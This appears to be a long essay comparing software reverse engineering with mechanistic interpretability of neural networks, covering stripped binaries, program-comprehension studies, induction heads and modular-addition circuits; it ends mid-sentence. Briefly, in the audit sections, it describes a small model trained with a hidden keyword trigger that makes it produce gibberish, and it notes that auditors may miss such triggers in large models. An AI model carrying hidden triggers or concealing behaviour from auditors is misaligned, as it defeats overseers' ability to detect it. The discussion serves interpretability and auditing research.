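# What software reverse engineering can teach people who read neural networks

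## Compiled programs and trained networks: what the reader has to work with

Software reverse engineering means figuring out how a finished program works without its source code or design documents. Security analysts do it to find out what malware does, look for vulnerabilities in commercial products, and check whether a device still contains code with a known flaw. They normally start from a binary, which is the program in the machine code that a processor runs.

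Mechanistic interpretability is a younger field with a similar task. Its researchers try to explain a trained neural network's behaviour by the computations inside it, starting from a file of unexplained numbers, billions of them in a large language model. They often call this work reverse engineering. If the name fits, they could learn a good deal from people who read binaries, who have had decades to develop tools and habits. How much they could learn depends on how similar trained networks are to compiled programs.

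### From source code to a stripped binary

A programmer writes source code in a language such as C. The source contains names for variables and functions (blocks of code that each do one job), types that fix what kind of value a variable can hold, and comments for other programmers. A compiler translates it into machine code, where functions and data have only an address and a size, according to an Oracle article on symbol tables. The names go into a separate list, the symbol table, for debuggers and similar tools. Stripping a binary (the compiled file) deletes most of that list. Nance and Eagle (2026), in *The Ghidra Book*, a manual for one of the main reverse-engineering tools, point out that the stripped file is smaller and behaves exactly as before, so vendors have little reason to leave the names in. In an example from *SK2Decompile* (2025), a paper on translating binaries with language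 models, functions with names like `deadlock_search` and `change_victim` appear after stripping under labels like `sub_100390`, where the digits are a memory address.

The function `xmlFreeEntity` shows how this affects a reader. It belongs to LibXML2, a library for handling XML documents. *Behavioral Containment* (Yang, Luo and Li, 2026) prints the function's source next to the output of a decompiler, a tool that rewrites machine code as approximate C. The function frees the memory of an "entity", a named piece of content that a document can refer to. It first checks that the entity exists. Then it looks up the document's dictionary (a shared table of strings), frees the entity's child nodes if they belong to it, frees each of its six strings unless the dictionary owns the string, and frees the entity itself. A programmer who has never seen the library could work out most of this from the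 names in the source alone.

In the stripped version, the function is `FUN_0013a1f0`, one of about 2,300 in the file, and the entity is `param_1`. Where the source has `entity->children`, the decompiled code has `*(long *)(param_1 + 0x18)`, which means the value 24 bytes past the address in `param_1`. The document is at 64 bytes and the ownership flag at 128, but nothing in the file connects those numbers with documents or ownership. To make the code faster, the compiler also split the function into separate paths for entities with and without a document, so a test the programmer wrote once now appears twice. The decompiler then introduced errors, and two of the calls show fewer arguments than they have in the source.

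Compilation removes names and comments, and most types. Won, Ma and Jin (2026) show a related loss in *REBENCH*, where a programmer had grouped three values into one structure and the decompiler returned three unrelated variables. Dramko, Lacomis and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Taxonomy of C Decompiler Fidelity Issues* that a program does not need this information to run, so compilers drop or simplify it to make the program smaller and faster.

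Other information survives stripping because the program needs it. Two of the functions that `xmlFreeEntity` calls, `xmlFreeNodeList` and `xmlDictOwns`, keep their names in the stripped file because other programs that use LibXML2 find them by name. Oracle's article explains that these names are kept in a second, smaller symbol table, which the system consults at run time and stripping does not remove. The names of functions that a program borrows from shared libraries, such as `printf`, survive in the same way. The reader loses these names if the builder copies the library into the program itself. When Nance and Eagle did this with a small example, it grew from 12,944 bytes to 963,504. They say that a reader of such a file has no easy way to tell library functions from the rest.

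Text strings also stay, because the program has to print its error messages and prompts, and standard tools can list them. The control flow mostly stays too. For example, when the document has a dictionary, the source and the binary of `xmlFreeEntity` perform the same operations in the same order, with a few additions in the binary. Yang and colleagues built a search method on this regularity. Given a function's source, it ranked the right function in a stripped binary first in 77.87% of 32,008 searches, against 45.69% for the best earlier method. This is a fair measure of how much of a function's behaviour can still be read once the names are gone, although some of the misses may be due to the method rather than the compiler.

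### What a language model consists of

A language model takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. It does this in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the layer before, multiplies them by other numbers called weights, adds up the products, and usually passes the sums through a simple nonlinear function. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every input. The numbers the layers compute are called activations, and they depend on the input. A neuron is one unit of a layer, with one activation.

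According to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), the mechanisms that interpretability researchers look for are features, circuits and learned algorithms. A feature is a direction in a layer's activations that stands for one property of the input or output. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), if two features are present with strengths *x*₁ and *x*₂ and directions *W*₁ and *W*₂, the layer holds the vector *x*₁*W*₁ + *x*₂*W*₂. In networks that turn words into vectors, for example, subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" leads to "queen", as though there were a direction for gender. A circuit is a set of connected features that together carry out an identifiable computation. For example, features for wheels and windows might feed a feature for cars.

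In superposition, a layer stores more features than it has dimensions, so features share units and the activity of one looks like faint activity in others. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated this in small networks, where it appeared when each feature was rarely active, because the benefit of storing extra features then outweighed the interference.

A reader who looks at a single weight by itself learns that one activation raises or lowers another by some amount, which is about as informative as `param_1 + 0x18`.

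### Olah's correspondences

In a short note, *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022), Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, treats a network's weights as a kind of binary and its architecture as the exotic machine that runs it. He matches the other parts as follows.

| Ordinary computer program | Neural network |
|---|---|
| Reverse engineering | Mechanistic interpretability |
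| The binary | The weights |
| The processor (or software standing in for one) that runs it | The architecture |
| What memory holds while the program runs | The activations of each layer |
| A variable, kept at some place in memory | A feature, kept in a single neuron or along a direction |

Olah used the table to argue about priorities, starting from the number of possible inputs. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ inputs of only ten tokens, and nobody can understand a network by going through them all. Considering only realistic inputs, an approach Olah had once favoured, still leaves far too many, because any object could enter a photograph from any side. Some researchers avoid the problem by studying tiny networks with few inputs, or by explaining a network's behaviour only near one particular input.

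Programs, like neural networks, can have too many possible inputs to check one by one. Olah argues that reverse engineers can still understand programs because code describes behaviour without listing every input. For example, a few lines of sorting code describe how to sort any list. A network's weights are also a finite description of everything it does, so in principle people could understand networks the same way.

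A line of code such as `y = x + 5` means nothing to a reader who does not know what *x* and *y* represent. Similarly, a weight only relates some activations to others, so readers can't understand it without knowing what those activations represent. A layer's activations form a vector with thousands of entries, so the reader again faces too many possibilities. Programmers cope with memory, which is just as large, by dividing it into variables and thinking about one or two at a time. Olah concludes that a network's activations need the same treatment, and that finding its variables is "arguably" the central task of the field. Olah considers modularity less important. A program written as one giant function would be hard to read, but Olah calls the prospect of a program whose memory has no coherent variables "terrifying".

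The argument is good, but it depends on an assumption, which Olah states openly, that the activations consist of pieces that make sense separately. It also shows only that a description exists, and gives little idea of how much work it would take to read. On size, Olah answers that people have eventually understood compiled operating systems. But at two bytes per weight, a model with 100 billion weights takes up 200 gigabytes, roughly a thousand times as much as a 200-megabyte program.

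### How far the comparison holds

A compiled program and a trained network are each complete, in that the cause of whatever they do is somewhere in the file. The reader can run either one on any input, as often as necessary, and record what happens inside. Biologists have no comparable access to the systems they study. *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021) lists as the first advantage of studying artificial networks that a researcher can obtain the response of every neuron to as many stimuli as desired. Programs and networks can also both be studied through static analysis (examining the code or weights at rest) and dynamic analysis (examining the system as it runs).

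Both also lose their names in much the same way. Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, gave the raw weights of small image classifiers to a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, with no tools and no way to run the networks. One network sorted pictures into the ten classes of a well-known public dataset, four of them vehicles and six animals, and Ahmed had changed the order of its outputs. Claude correctly found that outputs 2, 4, 5 and 7 formed a group. But it named the classes by the dataset's usual order, taking output 2 for "bird" when it was "airplane", and every pair of classes that it interpreted was wrong. This was a single run, but it illustrates the problem, because the weights contained the grouping but not the names. In a language model, the reader at least has the vocabulary, which names each input and output token. Like the names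 that survive in a stripped binary, these are found at the boundary with the outside world.

In 2022, Neel Nanda, another interpretability researcher, discussed the comparison with Itay Yona, an expert in reverse engineering software and hardware, and recorded their call in *Analogies between Software Reverse Engineering and Mechanistic Interpretability*. Yona told Nanda, who had assumed otherwise, that reverse engineers almost never aim to turn a whole program back into source code. The files range from a few megabytes to hundreds of megabytes, and reverse engineers try to learn as much as possible while translating as few instructions as possible. They run the program on many inputs, form guesses about how it works inside, and then look for the few pieces of evidence that would decide between those guesses.

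One of Yona's examples was a copy of Photoshop that asks for a serial number. A wrong number produces a pop-up window, and every pop-up must go through a system function with a known name, `MessageBoxA`. The analyst sets a breakpoint (an instruction to pause the program) at each place that calls this function, types in a wrong number, sees which breakpoint fires, and traces back from there to the code that checked the number. Nanda thought this mindset was close to that of interpretability and drew a research plan from it: train a small network to show some behaviour, study how it does so, extract the characteristic pattern, and scan a large network for the same pattern. Nanda would count a match only as non-rigorous evidence. The plan also depends on large networks solving the problem the way small ones do, which is not guaranteed.

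The same notes record what Nanda called a "big disanalogy". Software represents its inputs in standard ways, so an analyst knows what to look for before opening the binary. A program that opens an image has to store the height and width somewhere, and it probably has to decompress the file. Decompression involves a lot of floating-point multiplication, which is rare in other parts of a program. In a network, the researcher has to discover the representations, and that takes much of the effort.

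The larger difference behind this is that software has a programmer and a network does not. Yona advises thinking like the programmer and asking which of the many ways to implement a behaviour that person would have picked. A network's developers design the training process, but *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) observes that they almost never understand the mechanisms it produces. The paper gives the example of a small network that learned modular addition, the clock-style arithmetic in which 9 plus 5 makes 2. A person would add the numbers and carry, but the network used Fourier transforms, a tool from the mathematics of waves, and researchers understood this only in retrospect.

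Networks that do have an author give some idea of how much this matters. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, studied small game-playing networks whose weights OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had written directly, without training. Astra's network for Breakout, a game in which a paddle keeps a ball in the air, followed a plan: two units register the ball's direction, four more work out which column it will come down in, and the next layer steers the paddle there. Only 815 of its 20,486 weights are nonzero. Two language models had the weights and the rules of the game but could not run the network. Each translated it into a Python program, and both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 positions tested.

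Ordinary training, by contrast, gives nearly every weight a small value of its own. When Goworek and colleagues gave Astra networks they had trained on new games, it mostly recovered where things were on the board but missed the rules. For a version of Whac-A-Mole, it found all nine holes but mistook the action that whacks the mole for one that the player avoids. The two tests were not quite equal, because the translators could analyse the weights with Python, while Astra had no tools when it read the trained networks. Even so, the result suggests that a network is not hard to read simply because it is a network, since a planned one reads much like a program.

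Compilers also help the reader, because they produce code with known patterns. Nance and Eagle describe a tool that tries to identify the compiler from signatures in the file, and an experienced analyst learns to ignore the clutter that a given compiler adds. The closest thing to a compiler for a network is training, which works from examples and a numerical objective rather than translating source text. Training produces patterns too. Olah notes that the nonlinear functions in a layer often encourage features to line up with single neurons, much as hardware that works on bytes encourages programs to store one thing per byte. But little is known about such patterns. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* observes that interpretability research has concentrated on which mechanisms networks learn, and that how and why those mechanisms form remains largely open.

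The difference in how memory is divided is one of degree. The flattened structure in *REBENCH* shows that binaries lose some of the divisions between variables, and Olah grants that reverse engineers sometimes have to work out where one variable ends and the next begins. But they can rely on most bytes holding one thing, while people who read networks can't assume the same of a network's units. Sharkey and colleagues review evidence that many single neurons respond to several unrelated features, and that so do attention heads, which move information between positions in a language model's text. Superposition affects the weights as well as the activations. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) regard the resulting "interference weights" as a central obstacle to getting from explaining one output to explaining the network in general.

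The reader of a network also has no known correct answer to check against. Dramko and colleagues could grade decompilers by comparing their output with the original source of every function. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, write that interpretability has no precise notion of a valid interpretation. A wrong reading of a network can survive just because it sounds plausible, whereas evidence usually contradicts a wrong reading of a binary sooner or later.

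Some people doubt that a full reading of a network would help even if it were correct. In the discussion under *Mechanistic Interpretability as Reverse Engineering (follow-up to “cars and elephants”)*, a 2022 forum post, one participant argues that the main obstacle is people's ability to comprehend an explanation of such a complex system, however they obtain it. Another points out that large codebases with good comments and labels still contain bugs that their engineers never foresaw. These objections weaken the case for trying to understand everything, but they apply less to the kind of work Yona describes, which never aimed to do that.

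### The steps of the work, and the auditor's shortage of time

Sharkey and colleagues describe reverse engineering as three steps, which they think apply equally to an engine, a piece of software and a neural network. The first is decomposition, breaking the object into simpler parts. The second is description, forming hypotheses about what each part does and how the parts interact. The third is validation, testing those hypotheses. If they fail, the researcher goes back and improves either the descriptions or the decomposition. In software, tools do much of the decomposition before a person looks at anything, since a decompiler's output already contains proposed functions and variables. For networks, decomposition is itself a research problem, and mistakes in it carry over into the later steps.

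The same authors set a practical standard for understanding a network's decision-making: knowing enough about its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on unfamiliar inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal. That standard suits an audit, a time-limited examination of a model for harmful or hidden behaviour. As a test case, Goworek and colleagues trained a small language model to produce gibberish whenever a certain keyword appeared in its input. Someone who only chatted with such a model would probably never type the keyword, which is the main reason for an auditor to look inside.

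Time is short partly because an audit's findings are most useful before people start to rely on the model, and developers may replace it with a new version not long afterwards. There is also too much material. Goworek and colleagues remark that interpretability methods produce far more to inspect than anyone can read. They mention sparse autoencoders, tools that split activations into candidate features and find millions of them in one model. At one minute per feature, one person working 40 hours a week would need about eight years to inspect a million.

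## Top-down and bottom-up reading, and the patterns that trigger a guess

An auditor who would need years to read everything has to guess what most of a system does and check only some of it. Since the 1970s, researchers have studied how programmers handle a similar problem when they take over unfamiliar code. In their theories, a programmer reading bottom-up groups small pieces of code into larger units until a purpose becomes clear. A programmer reading top-down starts with a guess about what the program does and looks for evidence for or against it. The experiments behind these theories used source code, which is easier to read than a stripped binary, but anyone who takes a system apart can read in either direction.

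### A sorting routine read in both directions

The C function below has uninformative names, as a decompiler's output would. It takes a list of numbers, `a`, with `n` entries.

```
void f(int *a, int n) {
    for (int i = 0; i < n - 1; i++)
        for (int j = 0; j < n - 1 - i; j++)
            if (a[j] > a[j + 1]) {
                int t = a[j];
                a[j] = a[j + 1];
                a[j + 1] = t;
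            }
}
```

A bottom-up reader with patience and a knowledge of C can work out what the function does without guessing. The reader starts with the three innermost statements, which swap two neighbouring values by saving one, overwriting it with its neighbour, and putting the saved value in the neighbour's place. The `if` line limits the swap to pairs in which the left value is larger. The inner loop does this for each pair in turn, which carries the largest value to the end of the list. The outer loop repeats the process on the remaining entries, one fewer each time, so the function sorts the list in ascending order.

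A top-down reader notices a swap inside two loops, remembers that many sorting routines look like this, and guesses that the function sorts. The reader then checks the `>` sign to see whether the order is ascending or descending, and the loop limits to see whether the function covers the whole list. After looking closely at these three lines, the reader can move on. The swap served as a beacon, a recognisable pattern that suggests what code does before anyone reads it in full.

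The second reader was faster but risked guessing wrong, because functions that reverse or shuffle a list also swap values inside a loop.

### Building up from small pieces

Shneiderman and Mayer (1979), in *Syntactic/Semantic Interactions in Programmer Behavior*, explained bottom-up reading by the limits of memory. Short-term memory holds about seven items, so even a twenty-statement program does not fit. Programmers get around this by "chunking", which means replacing a group of statements with a short description of what the group does, then combining these descriptions into larger ones. This requires knowing general programming concepts, such as how to add up a list, as well as the grammar of a particular language.

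The evidence came from a memory test in which 79 people, from non-programmers to experienced professionals, tried to memorise two printed programs of about 20 statements each. One was a normal program, and the other had its lines shuffled. The non-programmers did about equally badly on both, while the professionals did badly on the shuffled program but very well on the normal one. The professionals' mistakes tended to preserve the program's meaning. For example, some replaced a variable's name with a different one everywhere it occurred. They had apparently remembered what the program did and rewritten it from that.

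Chunks can grow to any size. *Program Comprehension During Software Maintenance and Evolution* (von Mayrhauser and Vans, 1995), a survey of six theories, gives an example from an operating system. Some pointers and data form a linked list, and the list is the queue of jobs waiting for the processor. Together with a timer and some scheduling code, the queue makes up a scheduler that gives each job a turn. The scheduler is one part of process management.

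This only works if the pieces belong together. Shneiderman and Mayer describe a comprehension test in which thirty students of an assembly language each received one of three versions of the same program. Students whose version had subroutines with clear functions averaged 89.5 out of 100, those with one undivided block of code averaged 77.3, and those with arbitrary subroutines averaged 67.9. The differences narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance, and 39 students of another assembly language, whose course had neglected subroutines, did best with the undivided version. The evidence is mixed, but the theory does predict the low score for arbitrary subroutines, since a piece with no purpose of its own can't be summed up in a short description. This matters to people who read networks because they have to choose the pieces themselves.

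The best evidence for bottom-up reading comes from *Stimulus Structures and Mental Representations In Expert Comprehension of Computer Programs* (Pennington, 1986), which compares two accounts of how people understand programs. In the first, readers begin by organising a program by its control flow, meaning its sequences, loops and branches. In the second, they recognise stock "plans", such as keeping a running total, from a mental library of hundreds or even thousands. For example, a program that averages customers' orders has a line that sets the total to zero. The first account predicts that readers will store this line in memory with the other start-up lines next to it, while the second predicts that they will store it with a line much further down that adds each order to the total.

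People recognise a remembered item faster just after seeing another item stored with it, so Pennington used recognition times to test which lines of code programmers stored together. Eighty professional programmers studied eight 15-line fragments, taken from programs in real use, for four and a half minutes each. On average, they recognised a line 105 milliseconds faster after a line from the same control-flow unit than after one from the same plan. Among the quarter who understood the fragments best, the difference was 237 milliseconds.

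Their answers to questions about the code agreed with this result:

| What the question was about | Wrong answers |
|---|---|
| Single operations | 15% |
| The order in which statements run | 21% |
| How one value affects another | 28% |
| The program's state at a given point | 30% |
| What the program achieves | 34% |

So these programmers mostly knew what the lines did before they knew what the program was for. Pennington had expected the opposite.

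In a second study, forty of the same programmers spent 45 minutes on a 200-line program that tracked the space for cables in a building. They again did better on control flow than on purpose. They then had up to 30 minutes to modify the program, after which they made the fewest errors on data flow and purpose and more on control flow. Pennington suggests that programmers build one mental model of the program's steps and another of the real things the program is about, such as cables, and that the second takes time and some reason to build. The shift was larger in programmers who had to talk aloud as they worked, which suggests that extra time was not the only cause.

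These results count against the idea that experts recognize a plan just by looking at code, but they do not show that experts never do. A 15-line fragment with no context gives a reader little basis for a guess. Pennington considers this objection and answers that the context of a large program does not explain every part of it equally well, so people must read some parts with little help from context in ordinary work too.

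### Starting from a guess

In a theory published in 1983, Ruven Brooks argued that people understand a program by first guessing what it does and then checking the guess against the code. A programmer who writes software for a warehouse starts with facts about stock, turns them into accounting rules and then mathematics, and finally writes code. Brooks argued that a reader has to reconstruct this chain to understand the program. The reader starts with a vague hypothesis about the whole program and splits it into narrower ones, until each is specific enough to compare with particular lines. Beacons, which are patterns in the code that suggest a particular structure or operation, make this comparison quick.

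In von Mayrhauser and Vans's summary of the theory, a hypothesis can fail in three ways: the reader can't find any code that would confirm it, the same piece of code fits several hypotheses, or some code remains that no hypothesis explains. A careless reader will notice the first kind of failure but can easily miss the other two by stopping as soon as something fits.

Von Mayrhauser and Vans object that readers in Brooks's theory move only from purpose to code, whereas the programmers they observed moved both ways. Their own theory combines both directions. For example, a programmer reading unfamiliar code line by line notices a beacon for sorting and guesses that the code sorts something. They then work out what else should be true if it does, and search for that. If the search leads to code they do not recognise, they go back to reading line by line. Experts change direction easily and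 drop doubtful hypotheses much sooner than novices do.

This is probably the best description of the three, but it had little direct support when they proposed it. Of the experiments in their survey, only one on the elements of comprehension used a program of more than 40,000 lines, and two used medium-sized programs. Most of the rest used programs under 900 lines.

The account does match what Yona, the reverse engineer from the previous section, told Nanda. According to *Analogies between Software Reverse Engineering and Mechanistic Interpretability*, Yona sees beginners lose time tracing which value moves where, while experts ask what the code is for and examine the details only where they matter. Reverse engineers still need to understand registers and loops, but a common mistake is never switching to top-down reading. Yona thinks a mentor helps most by showing that it is acceptable to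 make an educated guess and move on.

### Experiments on beacons

In *Beacons in Computer Program Comprehension* (1986), Susan Wiedenbeck tested whether programmers use beacons, with the swap inside a sort as the main example. Experienced programmers and novices studied a short sorting program and then wrote down as much of it as they could remember. The experienced programmers remembered the lines of the swap much better than the rest of the program, while the novices did not. Fix, Wiedenbeck and Scholtz (1993) found a similar difference when experts and novices answered questions about a Pascal program. The experts understood the program partly by recognising recurring patterns, which the novices generally did not do.

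In these early studies, the researchers decided in advance which lines were the beacons. *The Roles Beacons Play in Comprehension for Novice and Expert Programmers* (Crosby, Scholtz and Wiedenbeck, 2002) tried to find out from programmers instead. Forty-five programmers rated, from 1 to 6, how likely it was that each of several lines came from a binary search, which finds an entry in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the part still to be searched. They gave the highest ratings to the line that contained the function's name. They also rated lines with meaningful variable names above the same lines without them.

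The line that calculates the midpoint, `m := (x + y) div 2`, is more interesting to someone who reads binaries, because recognizing it does not depend on names. It is central to the method, yet the advanced programmers rated it lower than the intermediate ones did. Crosby and colleagues suggest that the advanced group knew of many other programs that average two integers. If so, expertise includes knowing which patterns are only weak evidence of what a program does.

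In the second experiment, 30 programmers saw single lines and were asked which of three programs each came from. Advanced programmers got 66% of the binary-search lines right and intermediate ones 63%, compared with 33% for random guessing. The advanced group answered faster. In the third experiment, the researchers tracked the eyes of 19 people as they read a complete program. Adjusted for the length of each statement, experienced programmers looked longest at complex statements such as the midpoint calculation, while novices spread their attention almost evenly. This is weaker evidence that a line triggered a guess, because people may look at a line longer only because it is hard.

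In *Understanding Understanding Source Code with Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging*, Siegmund, Kästner and colleagues (2014) scanned the brains of 17 people while they worked out what short pieces of code did, and compared these scans with others taken while the same people looked for syntax errors. Understanding the code activated five brain regions, which other research links to working memory, attention and language. In a follow-up, *Measuring Neural Efficiency of Program Comprehension* (2017), Siegmund and other colleagues scanned 11 people reading code with and without meaningful cues. The relevant regions were significantly less active when the cues were present, according to the summary by Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) in *The Effect of Code Obfuscation on Human Program Comprehension*.

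This supports the idea that beacons save effort. But 11 people is a small sample, and less brain activity does not mean better understanding, because a reader who jumps to the wrong conclusion also saves effort.

### When a familiar pattern misleads

In *The Initial Stage of Program Comprehension* (1991), Wiedenbeck put a swap into a program that did not sort. Experienced programmers who saw it tended to conclude that the program sorted, an error she called "false comprehension". *Delocalized Plans and Program Comprehension* (Letovsky and Soloway, 1986) had warned of something similar in maintenance work, where a programmer in a hurry relies on clues from one part of the code and misses what another part does. Experience usually helps programmers predict what a program will do, but it can make their predictions worse when the code breaks a convention they take for granted.

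Nguyen and colleagues asked computer science students for the output of a function that builds a sequence by adding the last three numbers. It resembles the function for the Fibonacci sequence, which adds the last two. For the input 14, the correct answer was 927. One of the twelve answers from students who saw the function with its control flow intact was right. Most of the wrong answers were small Fibonacci numbers or numbers close to 14. Some of these students may have given up on a long calculation, but they seem to have guessed from a familiar pattern.

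How far a beacon should move a reader depends on how often the pattern appears where the guess is false. In terms of probability:

odds after seeing the pattern = odds before × (how often sorting functions contain it ÷ how often other functions contain it)

Suppose one function in 20 in a program sorts, so the odds are 1 to 19, and a swap inside a loop appears in 80% of the sorting functions and 4% of the others. The swap is 20 times as common in sorting functions, so seeing one raises the odds to 20 to 19, or about even. That is a very good reason to look at the function, but not enough to label it "sorts" without checking further. A comparison just before the swap would raise the odds again, because functions that reverse or shuffle a list don't need one.

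Yona's example of image decompression, from the notes of the call with Nanda, follows the same logic. If image-handling code calls a function, that is only weak evidence that the function decompresses images, but together with a large block of floating-point multiplication it becomes strong evidence.

Experienced reverse engineers have a sense of these frequencies because they have seen a lot of code. Nobody has comparable experience with networks, since few people have traced a network's computation in full. When a pattern turns up in a new model, researchers therefore have little evidence of how often it appears in networks that do something else.

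### Attention patterns as beacons

The best-known beacon in language models is the attention pattern of the induction head, a kind of attention head. A head's attention pattern shows how strongly each position in a text draws on each earlier one. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studies induction heads, which continue repeated sequences. If a text contains "Mrs Dursley" and later "Mrs", an induction head raises the probability of "Dursley".

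Two heads in different layers do this together. The first copies information about each token into the next position, so the position of "Dursley" also records that the token before it was "Mrs". When the model reaches the second "Mrs", the other head, called the induction head, attends to the position with that record and copies "Dursley" into the prediction.

To find induction heads, a researcher can give the model 50 random tokens and then the same 50 again. Nothing the model learned about ordinary language helps it predict random tokens, so it has to use the repetition. At each token in the second copy, an induction head attends to the position 49 places back, which holds the token that came next the first time. The attention pattern, drawn as a grid, shows a distinctive diagonal stripe. The test takes one run of the model, and a program can score every head.

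Olsson and colleagues found induction heads in models of many sizes. The heads formed early in training, during a short period when the models also became much better at using information from earlier in a text. The researchers showed by experiment that the heads caused much of this improvement in small models, but their evidence for larger models was mostly correlational.

The stripe shows where a head reads from, but not how the rest of the model uses the result. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". Induction heads are active at the second "John", and someone who knew only the standard account would expect them to promote whatever followed the first "John". In this circuit, they mainly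 signal that "John" has appeared twice, and later heads use that signal to avoid "John", which leaves "Mary". The beacon correctly identified the type of head, but someone relying on it alone would have misunderstood what the head does in this circuit.

### One circle, two algorithms

Another beacon comes from networks trained on modular addition, the clock-style arithmetic from the previous section. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied a small network that added two numbers and gave the remainder after division by 113. The numbers inside the network looked like noise, but a Fourier transform, which splits a signal into waves, showed that the network represented its inputs almost entirely as waves of a few frequencies.

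The waves place the numbers around a circle, like the hours on a clock face. For a given frequency, the number *a* sits at the angle *wa*, where *w* is a constant, and the network stores cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*). It combines two numbers by the school formula

cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*)sin(*wb*)

and the matching formula for the sine, which amounts to adding the two angles. Each possible answer *c* then receives a score of cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which is highest when *c* is correct. With a single frequency, some wrong answers score almost as well. The network adds up the scores for several frequencies, and only the correct answer comes out on top in all of them.

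A researcher who later found numbers arranged in a circle in another network could reasonably guess that it worked the same way, but Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) showed in *The Clock and the Pizza* that this guess can be wrong. They trained small networks to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 59, and many of the networks arranged the numbers in circles. Some of these used the method just described, which the paper calls the Clock, while others used a different method called the Pizza.

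A Pizza network averages the two points instead of adding their angles. The average lies halfway along the straight line between them, inside the circle, at

cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2) × (cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2), sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2))

The second pair of brackets contains a point on the circle at half the combined angle, and later layers can work out the sum from it. But the factor in front depends on the difference between the two numbers. If they lie almost opposite each other on the circle, their average falls close to the centre, and its direction is hard to read. The network then has to rely on other frequencies, for which the same two numbers are not opposite.

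This gives a way to tell the methods apart, since the score of the correct answer rises and falls with the difference between *a* and *b* in a Pizza network but hardly depends on it in a Clock network. Zhong and colleagues used this as one of their measures and found that fairly small design changes decided which method a network learned. Networks with standard attention tended to learn the Clock, while those with attention fixed to treat all positions equally tended to learn the Pizza. Some networks fell in between or ran several methods at once.

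So the circle is a beacon for arithmetic with waves, but it does not show which algorithm the network uses. This is Brooks's second kind of failure, in which the same evidence fits two hypotheses. Deciding between them took a specific test, which nobody would have run without knowing that the Pizza algorithm existed.

The two methods differ in detail but may share a general approach. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that both are versions of one scheme, in which each group of neurons narrows the answer down to a set of candidates, and the sets from different groups overlap only at the correct one. They found this scheme in several kinds of network. If they are right, a reader who recognised the circle would have understood the general approach and missed only the details. That may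 be enough to explain why a network gives correct answers, but not to predict which inputs it handles worst, since those differ between a Clock and a Pizza.

A false beacon can also come from the reader's expectations rather than the network, as when Claude assumed that the classes in Ahmed's image classifier were in the usual order.

### A small stock of patterns

Top-down reading depends on patterns the reader already knows. Von Mayrhauser and Vans note that a programmer could read new code entirely top-down only after mastering code that did the same task and had exactly the same structure. Programmers get partway there because they learn the same sorting and searching methods from textbooks and follow the same conventions, such as not leaving unused code in a program. Experts do noticeably worse on code that ignores these conventions.

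No textbook lists the patterns found in neural networks, but researchers know some of them well. These include induction heads, heads that attend to the previous token or to an earlier copy of the current one, the waves that networks use to do modular addition, and detectors for curves and edges in image models. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) compared five language models that differed only in the random numbers they started from, and found that between 1% and 5% of neurons had a counterpart in the other models that responded to the same inputs. This probably understates what the models share, because two models may store the same feature across different sets of neurons. But a reader still can't expect to recognise most neurons from having seen another model.

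The usual reply is that researchers can build up a stock of patterns by studying small models in detail. Reverse engineers learn in a similar way. In the notes from 2022, Yona recommends starting students on toy problems with an obvious starting point, then removing the hints, then moving to larger systems. Nanda thought at the time that interpretability was still mostly at the stage of building intuitions through detailed work. The plan to scan large networks for patterns found in small ones starts with such work.

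This has worked at least twice. Researchers first described induction heads in models with only two layers and later found them in much larger ones. The waves found in modular addition networks also appeared in larger models. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three language models with roughly six to eight billion weights, thousands of times as many as the networks trained only on modular addition. All three represented numbers as a helix, which combines circles with a straight line for size. Changing the helix changed the models' answers, and Kantamneni and Tegmark concluded that the models add with a form of the Clock.

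*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) gives a different account of addition in another large model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model adds 36 and 59, one path approximates the sum. Another works out the last digit, with features that act like entries in an addition table, such as one for numbers ending in 6 plus numbers ending in 9. A reader who knew only the Clock would not have expected an addition table. Still, the two accounts may be compatible, because features for last digits are also periodic and the two groups used different methods to analyze the models.

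Small models therefore seem more useful for forming hypotheses than for drawing conclusions. They also supply patterns only for behaviour that someone has thought to train into them. So far that has mostly been copying, arithmetic and simple grammar, whereas an auditor wants to recognise deception or a hidden trigger. Researchers can train small models with hidden triggers, as Goworek and colleagues did with their keyword, and study how the triggers work. But if triggers work differently in large models, a scan for the small model's pattern will miss them, and the auditor could easily conclude that there are none.

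## Deciding what to read and what to skip

A beacon helps only a reader who is already looking at the right part of the system. Studies of reverse engineers and programmers show how people choose which parts to look at, but their findings differ on how much a reader can safely skip.

### How professionals describe the work

Votipka, Rabin and colleagues (2019), in *An Observational Investigation of Reverse Engineers’ Processes*, interviewed 16 people with at least three years' experience. Eleven looked for vulnerabilities, four analysed malware, and one did both. Each chose a program they had recently taken apart and went through the work again while an interviewer watched and asked about their decisions. Three participants could not show confidential work and used practice programs instead. The interviews lasted 70 minutes on average, although the original jobs had taken from several hours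 to weeks.

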